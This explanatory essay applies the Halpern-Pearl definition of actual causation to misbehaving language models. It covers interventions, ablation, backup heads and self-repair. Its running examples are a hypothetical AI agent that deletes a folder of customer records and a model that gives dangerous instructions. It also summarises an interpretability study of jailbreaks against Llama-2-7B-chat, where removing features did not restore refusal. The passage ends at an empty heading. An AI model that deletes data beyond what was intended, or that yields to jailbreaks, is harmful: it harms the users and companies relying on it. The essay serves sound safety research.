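# Actual causation and neural network misbehavior: can "the cause" of a model's failure be identified?

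## What does it mean to say that one event caused another?

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one brought about the other. For example, an arsonist's match might have caused last Tuesday's forest fire, or faulty brakes might have caused a driver's crash this morning. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have long tried to define this relation exactly. Since about 2000, much of the work has used small mathematical models, in which researchers directly change an event and compute what would have followed.

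The same question comes up when a neural network misbehaves. Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a folder of customer records, and the engineers want to know what caused the deletion. It might have been the user's ambiguous request, a careless line in the company's standing instructions, something the network learned in training, an unlucky random draw, or several of these together. Philosophers developed their definitions of causation using examples about rocks, fires and gunshots, and it is an open question how well those definitions apply to a system with billions of numerical parts.

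Actual causation differs from general causation, also called type causation. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. The first can be true and the second false if asbestos caused David's tumour. Likewise, testers can run thousands of conversations and establish that long ones make a certain model more likely to ignore its instructions, but that would not settle whether the length of one particular conversation caused one particular deletion. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, adds that people usually make claims of actual causation after the fact, and that these claims matter especially for moral responsibility and legal liability.

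### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using constants called weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they don't change between conversations. The intermediate results, called activations, differ with every text.

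The last layer yields one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the operator can choose. Take a toy vocabulary of two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first token has a probability of 73 percent. At T = 0.5 the figure is 88 percent, and at T = 2 it is 62 percent, so a low temperature favours the leading token and a high one gives the others more of a chance. The software then samples: it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of such rounds. An unlikely token drawn early on becomes part of the input to every later round.

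The input usually has more than one writer. The company that deploys the model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that most users never see, and the user writes the user prompt. Software joins the two into one sequence, with markers to show where each begins, and the network processes the whole sequence. Many current systems also produce long reasoning before the answer. If part of the output is a command, other software carries it out, which is how a program that only produces text can delete a folder. The candidate causes of the deletion therefore include the two prompts, the weights, the temperature, the random draws and the software that gave the model access to the records.

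### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model provides a way to compute what would have happened otherwise. It is a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, causal modelling began in the statistics of the 1920s, notably with the American biologist Sewall Wright. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later made structural models the basis of a general theory of causation.

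Halpern's stock example is a forest fire. An arsonist drops a match, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns. Let MD, L and FF be variables for the match, the lightning and the fire, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If either one is enough to start the fire, the equation is FF = MD ∨ L, where ∨ means "or". If both are needed, the equation is FF = MD ∧ L, where ∧ means "and". Halpern (2008) explains in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that the equals sign works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. Dropping the match starts the fire, but a fire that starts in some other way does not make the arsonist drop a match.

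Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model. They represent background conditions, such as the dryness of the wood or the arsonist's motives, and a setting of all of them is called a context. The equations determine the values of the remaining variables, which are called endogenous. If the equations contain no loops, a context fixes every value, and one can work the values out in order. Only endogenous variables can be causes, so if the modeller leaves oxygen out or treats it as exogenous, oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire in that model.

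An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, by replacing the variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation alone. This is different from observing the value. Low air pressure causes both storms and falling barometers, so a drop in the needle is a reason to expect a storm, unless someone pushed the needle down with a finger.

The philosopher James Woodward is a leading defender of the interventionist view, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Not every way of changing X counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that Woodward and Hitchcock placed on an intervention used to test whether X affects Y. First, the intervention alone must fix the value of X. Second, it must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Third, it must not be caused by anything that affects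 Y by such a route. Fourth, it must leave the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path that runs through X. A drug trial without a placebo breaks the second condition, because receiving treatment may encourage patients and help them recover even if the drug does nothing.

Critics have called the view circular, since "intervention" is itself a causal notion. It is circular, but the circularity is fairly harmless because an experimenter can know that she has set X cleanly before she knows whether X affects Y. This is how we learn from experiments. But the handle idea doesn't settle which of the available handles caused the outcome on a given occasion.

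### The but-for test and where it fails

Courts have long treated an event as a cause of an outcome if, but for the event, the outcome would not have occurred. In a structural model, X = x is a cause of Y = y under this test if both hold and setting X to some other value changes Y. The idea goes back at least to a remark by David Hume in 1748. The philosopher David Lewis, who described a cause as "something that makes a difference", built an influential theory on it in 1973.

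The test gives the right answer in most everyday cases but fails in two kinds of situation. In overdetermination, two factors are present and each is enough for the outcome. If the match and the lightning were each enough to burn the forest, removing just one would not have prevented the fire, so neither passes the test and neither counts as a cause. The same would happen if an agent's system prompt and user prompt each contained an order to clear the folder and either order would have been enough.

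In preemption, one factor causes the outcome and thereby stops a backup that would otherwise have caused it. Halpern uses an example from the legal scholar Richard Wright, in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect. If Sharon had not fired, Victoria would still have died, yet Sharon plainly killed her and Paula did not. According to Hitchcock, writers have known since at least 1925 that the but-for test fails in such cases. Preemption is a harder problem than the overdetermined fire, because a good account has to distinguish the shot from the poison, while the two flames have equal status.

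Lewis's repair was to look for a chain. If d would not have happened without c, and e would not have happened without d, then c caused e, even if e would have happened without c. Suppose two children, Suzy and Billy, each have a rock to throw at a window. Billy lets Suzy throw first, but he would have thrown and broken the window if she had not. Without her throw, her rock would not have been in the air. By the time it was in the air, Billy had already held back, so without that flying rock the window would have survived. Suzy's throw therefore counts as a cause of the window breaking.

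But suppose that Billy also throws, a moment later. Now there is no point at which removing Suzy's rock would save the window, so no chain connects her throw to the window breaking. Lewis's definition also counts too many events as causes. If Suzy throws and Billy leaps up to block her rock, her throw led to the block and the block kept the window intact, so by Lewis's definition her throw caused the window to stay intact. Hitchcock reports that most people reject that conclusion.

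### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for test and changed the circumstances in which one applies it. Their definition has gone through three versions. The modified version, which Halpern published alone in 2015, is the simplest. Take a model M and a context u. Let X stand for one variable or several, and let φ be the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

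- AC1 (factuality): X = x and φ both actually occur.
- AC2 (dependence under a contingency): there is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that φ does not occur when one sets X to x′ and holds every variable in W at its actual value w*. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ.
- AC3 (minimality): no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The set W, held at its actual values, is the contingency. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

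If the forest fire needs both the match and the lightning, each passes the but-for test and is a cause. If either is enough, changing one of them leaves the fire burning no matter what else we hold fixed, but changing both prevents it. The cause is therefore the pair, and the match and the lightning are each only part of a cause. This distinction separates the two causal structures. In a later book, Halpern suggested treating "part of a cause" as what people ordinarily mean by "cause", and Beckers (2021) adopts the same reading in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*.

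Preemption calls for more variables. In the standard case Suzy and Billy both throw at a bottle, both aim perfectly, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Halpern uses five variables: ST and BT for the two throws, SH and BH for Suzy's and Billy's rocks hitting the bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering. The context makes both children throw, and the other equations are as follows (¬ means "not"):

- ST = 1
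- BT = 1
- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit, a condition that represents her rock arriving first. The bottle shatters if either rock hits it. Applying these rules in order gives the first row of the table, and each later row shows an intervention.

| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
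| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy does not throw, SH held at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the bottle shattering. She threw and the bottle shattered, so AC1 holds. The but-for test fails in the second row because without her throw, SH drops to 0, Billy's rock hits, and the bottle shatters anyway. The third row also removes her throw but holds BH at its actual value of 0 (Billy's rock hit nothing). Now neither rock hits and the bottle survives, which satisfies AC2 with W = {BH}. AC3 holds automatically because the candidate cause is a single variable.

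Billy threw too, so AC1 holds for his throw. Without his throw, SH would still be 1 and the bottle would still break. Holding other variables at their actual values does not change this. Holding ST or SH at 1 keeps the bottle broken, and holding BH at 0 has no effect because BH would be 0 without his throw anyway. AC2 therefore fails, and Billy's throw is not a cause. It is not part of a cause either, because any combination that includes his throw and passes AC2 would also pass with his throw removed.

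In the third row, Billy's well-aimed rock somehow fails to hit an intact bottle. This is peculiar, but AC2 does not require a contingency to be naturally possible. The result also depends on including SH and BH in the model. With only the throws and the shattering, the equation would be BS = ST ∨ BT, which has the same form as the overdetermined fire, and Billy's throw would get the same verdict as Suzy's. Halpern and Pearl openly accepted this dependence in *Causes and Explanations*. In their view, the argument should be about which model better represents the situation.

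In earlier versions, AC2 also allowed the variables in W to be set to values they never had, subject to further restrictions. These versions still misidentified some causes. In a case by Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The original 2001 version lets us suppose that B shot and C did not. The prisoner would then have died only if A loaded the gun, so A's loading counts as a cause of the death, even though B's gun played no part in it. Halpern and Pearl tightened the restrictions in 2005, but more counterexamples followed. In one, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. If there is also a third candidate, for whom nobody votes, both early versions count the votes for B as causes of A's victory. Allowing the variables in W to take only their actual values avoids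 the wrong result in both cases. Hitchcock thinks the 2001 version could also handle the prisoner case if the model had one more variable.

### The NESS test

Lawyers had meanwhile developed their own repair, which Hart and Honoré first described and Wright worked out in detail. An event is a cause if it is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set, meaning that some set of conditions that actually held was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without the event. In the overdetermined fire, lightning and dry wood form such a set, and the lightning is necessary to it, so the lightning is a cause regardless of whether the fire would have happened without it. The match is a cause by the same reasoning, as part of its own set.

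The philosopher John Mackie proposed a close relative, the inus condition (an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition). Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, argues that it handles preemption better than Mackie himself realized. In one example, a prince breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it, while the sultan's mother stands ready to throw another if he misses. The throw, the ball's clear path, the jar's position and the laws of physics are together enough for the breakage, but the other conditions are not enough without the throw. Adding the mother's readiness to the set would make the throw redundant, but the account requires only one set in which it is not. Testing for redundancy means removing the throw from the set, not imagining what would have happened if the prince had kept still, so the mother's backup throw doesn't affect the result.

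The test's weak point is that, as Halpern objected in 2008, the legal writers never properly defined "sufficient". In the model above, the bottle shatters whenever Billy throws, whatever Suzy does. If "sufficient" means only that the outcome is guaranteed, then Billy's throw is sufficient by itself, and the test wrongly counts it as a cause. The test needs a notion of sufficiency that reflects how the outcome actually came about. Billy's rock could break the bottle only if the bottle was still standing when the rock arrived, and it was not.

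Beckers defined six formal notions of sufficiency and combined each with two readings of necessity, giving twelve definitions. One of them is equivalent to the modified HP definition, so the two traditions are closer than they look, although Beckers recommends a different one of the twelve. Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and in 2021 Hitchcock concluded that none so far matched people's judgments perfectly.

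### Why a neural network is an unusual case

Investigators of a car crash know what it means for brakes to fail or a road to be wet. They have trouble with the equations, because they have to estimate how the car would have behaved with good brakes and cannot run the crash again. With a neural network, the difficulty is almost entirely in saying what the events are that might have caused the failure.

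Anyone who has the model's weights has every equation, since each activation is a fixed function of earlier activations and weights. The equations contain no loops, because the model's output feeds back only into later rounds, whose activations count as new variables. If the operator has recorded the random draws, they can go into the context along with the prompts. The result is a structural causal model of the kind the HP definition assumes, though vastly larger than the Suzy and Billy examples.

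Interventions are easy as well. A researcher can stop a run halfway, overwrite one activation and let the computation continue. The new value comes from the researcher alone and affects only what lies downstream, so Woodward's conditions hold about as cleanly as they ever do in an experiment. Unlike a historian or accident investigator, she can replay the same episode with only that difference, apart from small rounding effects in the hardware. This requires access to the weights, which outsiders have only if the developer has published them. Users of a closed commercial model can change the prompt and a few settings. Changing the prompt is less precise, because swapping one word for another may change the number of tokens and shift the position of everything after it.

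It is hard to know what a neural network's variables stand for. Whoever drew up the causal model of Suzy's throw decided that ST means that Suzy throws, but nobody assigned a meaning to the 1,204th activation in layer 31 at the 87th token. Training produced that activation because it helped to predict text, and whatever it represents may be spread over thousands of other activations too. Under the HP definition, its having the value 0.83 might well be an actual cause of the deleted folder. That could be correct and still be no use to an engineer who wants to know whether the model misread the request. Researchers have found interpretations for some patterns of activations, but they don't have anything close to a complete set for any large model.

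Even a complete causal model does not by itself determine which events are actual causes. Hitchcock describes actual causation as an overlay on a more basic causal skeleton. The model's equations give the skeleton, because they fix what would follow from any intervention, but picking out the actual causes also requires a definition of actual causation. Hitchcock suspects that the overlay may be partly subjective, as the concept of justice may be, while the skeleton is objective. Engineers can inspect a neural network's skeleton in full, but those with the missing folder still have to choose which variables to describe it in and which definition to apply.

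## Which factors count as causes when a failure depends on all of them?

Harm from a language model usually requires several things to go wrong in the same conversation. Suppose that a deployed model gives a user dangerous instructions if and only if four conditions hold. The user writes an unusual prompt, the weights carry a harmful disposition (a tendency to answer such prompts harmfully), the random draws produce a harmful opening to the answer, and no output filter is active. An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer and can block it before the user sees it. Let P, D and S equal 1 if the unusual prompt, the disposition and the harmful opening are present, let F equal 1 if a filter is active, and let H stand for the harm. The equation is

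H = P ∧ D ∧ S ∧ ¬F

In the actual conversation P = D = S = 1 and F = 0, so H = 1.

Each of the four factors is a but-for cause. H would have been 0 if the prompt had been ordinary (P = 0), the weights had lacked the disposition, the opening had been harmless or the filter had been active. Every but-for cause is an actual cause under the HP definition, so all four qualify, with an empty contingency. There are no joint causes. For example, the prompt and the disposition together would satisfy AC2, but AC3 excludes the pair because each satisfies AC2 alone.

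The HP definition does not rank the four factors. It determines only whether each one is a cause, regardless of how rare it was, how long it had been there or who could have changed it. The missing filter has the same status as the prompt, even though it is an absence. A more realistic equation, in which the opening depends on the prompt and the weights as well as on the random draws, would not change which factors count as causes. A developer who blames the prompt and a user who blames the model have each named a cause, and neither can use the definition to rule out the other's.

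The same equation gives a different pattern when no harm occurs. Suppose the disposition and the harmful opening are present, but the prompt is ordinary and the filter is active. Neither changing the prompt nor switching off the filter would have led to harm on its own, so only the ordinary prompt and the active filter together are a cause of the safe outcome. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) describes the same structure in a plan that needs two tasks. If a team leaves one task undone, that omission is the cause of the plan's failure, but if it leaves both undone, the cause is the two omissions together. An operator who applies the but-for test to each protection in a well-protected system might therefore conclude that none of them does anything.

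### Many small contributors

In the four-factor case, every factor is necessary. But most outcomes inside a network come from sums. Thousands of activations raise or lower a token's score, and the network picks the token if the total is high enough. A vote is the simplest model of this. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, uses a vote with 11 voters, where six votes are enough to win.

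If the result is 6–5, any one of the six winning voters could have reversed it by switching sides, so each of the six votes is a but-for cause. If the result is 11–0, no single switch would reverse it, even with other votes held at their actual values, because those are all votes for the winner. Reversing it takes six switches, which would leave the winner with five votes. Any six voters will do, so every set of six voters is a joint cause and no other set is. There are 462 such sets, and each voter belongs to 252 of them. *What caused what?* (2017) notes that the modified HP definition allows joint causes to overlap in this way.

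Results between these two extremes follow the same rule. If the winner has m votes, each joint cause has m − 5 members.

| Votes for the winner | Votes in each cause | Number of causes | Degree of responsibility of each vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 21 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 3 | 56 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 4 | 126 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 1/5 |
| 11 | 6 | 462 | 1/6 |

The last column gives the degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern proposed because a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a narrow win from a landslide. They started from the original 2001 version of the HP definition, under which each vote in the 11–0 win is a cause by itself, since that version lets us imagine other voters switching. The degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that vote. At 6–5 no other change is needed, so the degree is 1.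 At 11–0 five other voters have to switch first, so it is 1/6. A factor that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

Alechina and colleagues give a version of the formula for the modified definition, in which the degree is 1/k, where k is the smallest possible combined number of variables in the joint cause and variables held fixed. The two formulas agree for votes but differ for Suzy's throw in the five-variable model of the bottle. The older formula gives the throw a degree of 1, because holding Billy's rock at its actual value changes nothing. The newer one counts the held variable and gives 1/2.

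*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses that degrees of responsibility don't behave like probabilities. In the 6–5 vote, for example, each of the six winning votes has a degree of 1, so together they add up to 6. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure captures, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility. But it can't rank the four factors behind the harmful answer, because each has a degree of 1.

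Chockler and Halpern add a second measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to have, averaged over the situations she considers possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Now suppose an operator leaves the output filter off, believing that the other three conditions will coincide in one conversation in 10,000. Her degree of blame for harm in the next conversation is 1/10,000, even if the harm occurs and the missing filter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If test reports available to her gave a rate of one in 50, that figure arguably applies instead, and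 Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ over whether to use what the agent believed or what she should have believed. They also warn that neither measure accounts for the agent's intentions or the alternatives open to her, so neither settles moral responsibility.

### Unequal contributions and single weights

Activations contribute different amounts to a network's output, so Halpern's example of two polluters resembles a network more closely than equal votes do. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company's dumping is a cause. If 50 kilograms is enough, neither company's dumping is a cause by itself, but the two together are. If it takes 80 kilograms, the larger company's dumping is the only cause, and the smaller company's is not even part of a cause, although Halpern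 observes that the law would typically treat it as a contribution.

Whether a small contributor counts as a cause can also depend on what else the large contributor could have done. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, her dose alone is the cause of his death. If her only alternative was half a dose, changing her dose alone would still leave a lethal total, so Jane's dose becomes part of a joint cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why the status of Jane's action should depend on options that Julie never took.

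Researchers face the same problem when they ablate part of a network, which means removing its contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. With two activations in place of the two doses, the larger one is the sole cause of the output if a researcher sets it to zero. If she sets it to its average instead, and that average is half its actual value, the smaller activation becomes part of a joint cause, even though the original run hasn't changed.

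A single weight in a large model is usually like one voter in a landslide. With 1,000,001 equal voters on the same side, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/500,001, and the number of joint causes is enormous. But a weight's degree of responsibility depends on the margin. If a harmful token beat its nearest rival very narrowly, removing any one of a great many weights would have changed the choice, and each of those weights is a but-for cause with a degree of 1. Two failures might come from the same harmful disposition and differ only in how narrowly the harmful token won, yet millions of weights would each be a cause by itself in the narrow case and none would be in the other.

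The degree of responsibility is therefore a poor guide to which weights carry the disposition, but it is useful for judging how fragile an outcome was. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to assess fault tolerance, since a system can keep working after losing any one component only if no component has a degree of responsibility of 1 for its success. Similarly, when every weight has a tiny degree of responsibility for a failure, editing any single weight is unlikely to prevent it.

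All this assumes a limit on how far we may change a weight. AC2 requires only that some alternative value would have prevented the outcome. A weight can be any number, and setting almost any weight to an extremely large value would probably prevent the dangerous instructions by turning the output into gibberish. Without a limit, nearly every weight is a but-for cause of nearly everything the model writes. The comparison with voters works only if the modeller restricts the alternatives, for example by allowing a weight to take only its actual value or zero.

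### When one component makes up for another

Votes and doses add up in a fixed way. Inside a network, one component's contribution can change when researchers remove another.

Each layer of a typical language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a block of artificial neurons that processes each token's information separately. To find out which components matter for a behaviour, researchers ablate them or use activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another run. In an example from Mueller (2024), *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, a model reads "The manager" and should continue with "is". The researcher records a component's activation on "The managers", inserts it into the run on "The manager", and measures how far the model's scores move towards "are". This applies the but-for test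 to one component at a time, and Mueller argues that it brings two of the test's problems into the study of networks.

An outcome need not depend on every earlier event in a chain of dependence, which is why Lewis's definition wrongly made Suzy's throw a cause of the window staying intact when Billy blocked her rock. Similarly, a mention of poison in a prompt might activate a component of a language model that produces a refusal, which keeps the answer harmless. The mention did not cause the harmless answer, since the answer would have been harmless without it. The HP definition correctly excludes the mention as a cause, because removing it never changes the outcome, whatever else we hold fixed.

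Mueller cites a 2016 book by Halpern, according to which dependence carries through a chain of three variables if every route from the first to the last runs through the middle one, and the first can bring about every value of the middle one. Single neurons and attention heads will rarely meet these conditions, because so many of them work in parallel. The whole set of activations that one layer passes to the next does form a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to interpret.

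An engineer who traces a failure backwards and keeps only components with a measurable effect on the harmful answer could find the final steps and miss how the model reached them. Something similar happened when Marks and colleagues mapped how Pythia 70M, a very small open model, continues a numbered list. Their map was made of features, which are patterns of activation that researchers have isolated and can often interpret. It showed a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, with nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's output, and found a chain from features that detect particular numbers to features that detect lists of numbers and then increasing sequences.

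Redundancy is the other problem. In one of Mueller's examples, one neuron responds to geographical terms, another responds to political terms, and either can almost fully activate a third neuron, which predicts country names. Removing one of the two barely affects the third, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will discard both. As in the forest fire where the match and the lightning were each enough, the pair is the cause under the HP definition. Finding the pair requires removing both neurons at once, and a network with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time.

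In 2024, however, Mueller conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects often add up, and ablation can detect each one. There was better evidence for preemption.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Mueller's first example of preemption is the backup heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Wang and colleagues had reported these heads while studying how the model predicts which name completes a sentence. A backup head has little effect while the main head is working, but when researchers ablate the main head, the backup takes over some of its function.

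In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated a whole attention layer while a model was recalling a fact, another attention layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. They also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of the leading token. This could hide some of the damage too, because those layers may reduce the score less when an ablation has already weakened that token.

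Researchers have continued to study self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). The important point for actual causation, already clear from the early cases, is that a small effect after ablation does not show that the component did little in the original run.

The HP definition deals with this by holding the backup fixed at its actual value. In an invented example, a main head adds 3 points to the score of a harmful token, a backup head adds nothing, and the highest-scoring rival token has 1.5 points.

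| Situation | Main head adds | Backup head adds | Harmful token's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 3 | 0 | 3 | harmful token |
| Main head ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 | harmful token |
| Main head ablated, backup held at its actual value | 0 | 0 | 0 | rival token |

In the second row, the ablation seems to show that the main head is irrelevant, just as Suzy's throw seems irrelevant if Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. The third row holds the backup at its value from the original run, which corresponds to Billy's rock hitting nothing. The model then no longer outputs the harmful token, so the main head's activity is an actual cause, with the backup as the contingency. Under the newer formula, its degree of responsibility is 1/2.

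Doing this in a real network takes two runs. The researcher first runs the prompt normally and records the activations. In the second run, she ablates the main head and replaces the backup head's output with its recorded value before later layers use it, while the rest of the network computes as usual. This procedure applies AC2. She must fix the backup head's output rather than that of a later component that merely passes on the main head's signal, because fixing the later component would mask the main head's effect. The procedure does not settle whether a network state with both heads silent is realistic enough to count as evidence.

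Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the main component and miss the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensates fully, ablating the main component doesn't change the output, so ablation misses both. Mueller also recommends injecting high activations into inactive components to see whether the behaviour appears. This is a good way to find backups, but it shows what a component can do, not what it did in a particular run. Billy's rock, similarly, could have broken the bottle but was not a cause of its breaking. An engineer who wants to prevent the next failure still needs to know about the backup, because it could take over if only the actual cause were removed.

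Averages over many prompts can hide the same distinction. Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a web page that proposes HP tests for network components, gives the example of an attention head with an average patching score of 0.5 over 100 inputs. The head might contribute moderately every time, or it might be decisive for half the inputs and irrelevant for the rest. The page describes a program that would test individual runs, but nobody has written it yet. Its version of AC2 would allow contingencies in which variables take values that never occurred.

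### A failed attempt to restore refusal

A study of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training, shows how hard it can be to tell redundancy from a poor choice of components. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tested 30 jailbreaks on Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B-chat and paired each with a harmless prompt. Four of the 30 jailbreaks succeeded.

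For each layer they studied, the researchers trained a small additional network that re-expressed the output of the layer's MLP as a combination of up to 4,096 patterns, called features. They then built an attribution graph for each prompt, mapping which features were active and roughly how strongly each influenced others. They compared the two graphs in each pair to find the features that appeared only under the jailbreak. In each of the four successful cases, they set to zero the three features whose activation had risen most compared with the harmless prompt, but the model still did not refuse.

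Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks spread their effects over many features, which make up for one another when some are missing. They say related features became more active after the ablation in a preliminary analysis, but they do not present the data. They also found that jailbreaks succeeded more often when influence had shifted further between paths through the graph (a correlation of 0.46), though that figure is very uncertain because only four jailbreaks succeeded. The researchers ran another 500 pairs, but the two prompts in each pair had unrelated topics and their graphs shared no paths, so the measure was zero every time and could not test the finding.

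Wagle and colleagues acknowledge the simpler explanation that they removed the wrong features. They chose features by how active they were, but a very active feature may have little influence on the output. The removed features also made up only about 15 percent of the activation that had emerged under the jailbreaks. Similarly, removing two voters from an 11–0 vote doesn't change the outcome, and this is no evidence that the other nine compensated for their absence.

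In one of the four cases, only three features had emerged, so the ablation must have removed all of them, yet the model still did not refuse. The small share of activation cannot explain that result. Compensation might explain it, but the method might also have missed relevant features. The graphs covered at most the first ten of the model's 32 layers, and the method excluded any feature that was equally active under the harmless prompt. The excluded features could well include some that help the model give ordinary technical explanations, and a harmful explanation may depend on them just as much.

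In HP terms, the experiment shows that zeroing those features was not enough to restore refusal while the rest of the network was free to respond. The features may be part of a larger joint cause, they may be causes whose effect a backup concealed, or they may have played no part. The published evidence favours a poor choice of features over redundancy, because the selection method had known faults and the evidence for compensation is unpublished. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by choosing features by their measured effect on the answer, ablating them, noting which other features became more active, and repeating the ablation with those others held at their original values. If refusal returned only in the repeat, the model had been compensating.

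## How does the choice of variables change the answer?

As the example of Suzy's and Billy's throws showed, a verdict under the HP definition depends on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, distinguish this choice from the choice of equations. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and interventions can test them. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective, even when nobody disputes the equations, because no set of variables is uniquely correct.

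### One deletion described three ways

Suppose the agent that deleted a folder of customer records had a careless line in its system prompt telling it to clear out old folders, and the user also asked it to clear out that folder. The company had given the agent permission to delete files, and no filter held delete commands for a person to approve.

The first description uses only the text and the result. L stands for the careless line, U for the user's request and R for the loss of the records. Engineers replay the run without one or both pieces of text and find that the records survive only if both are removed, so R = L ∨ U. As in the overdetermined forest fire, the line and the request together are the cause.

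The second description looks inside the network. Suppose researchers find one feature, FL, that is active when the agent acts on a standing order, and another, FU, that is active when it acts on a user's order. The first suppresses the second:

- FL = L
- FU = U ∧ ¬FL
- R = FL ∨ FU

These equations give the same result as R = L ∨ U for every combination of the two texts. In the actual run, FL was 1 and FU was 0. If we remove the careless line and hold FU at 0, the records survive, so the line is a cause by itself. Removing the user's request does not save the records, whatever else we hold fixed, so the request is not even part of a cause.

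The third description covers the company's decisions. Let C mean that the agent issues the delete command, A that it has permission, and N that there is no filter. Then R = C ∧ A ∧ N, and all three are but-for causes.

The third description is compatible with the other two. Those two treat the permission and the missing filter as background, so they leave open whether either is a cause. In a combined model, R = (L ∨ U) ∧ A ∧ N, the permission and the missing filter are still but-for causes. In a similar example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a traffic engineer blames a car crash on the road design, a sociologist on the pub near the highway, and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup, and all three can be right.

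The first two descriptions conflict, because the user's request is part of a cause in one and not in the other. Neither contains a false equation, but the text-level model has no variable that shows which order the agent acted on. Halpern and Hitchcock use the Suzy and Billy example to show that, to argue that one rival rather than the other was the cause, a model needs a variable that would have had a different value if the other had been the cause. In court, that variable might be the side on which a bullet entered the body. In the agent's case, it is either of the two features.

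Sometimes a wider range of values has the same effect. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss soldiers who hear both a sergeant and a major order them to march, and who would obey the major if the orders conflicted. An equation can express that rule only if the officers' variables have a third value, for some other order, besides "march" and silence. Similarly, suppose L and U can each also take the value "keep the folder", and tests show that the agent follows the system prompt in any conflict. Changing the careless line to "keep the folder" now saves the records, so the line is a but-for cause, while no change to the user's request makes any difference. The engineers reach the same verdict as under the second description without looking inside the network, but they are now comparing the line with a contrary order instead of with no order.

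### When extra variables matter

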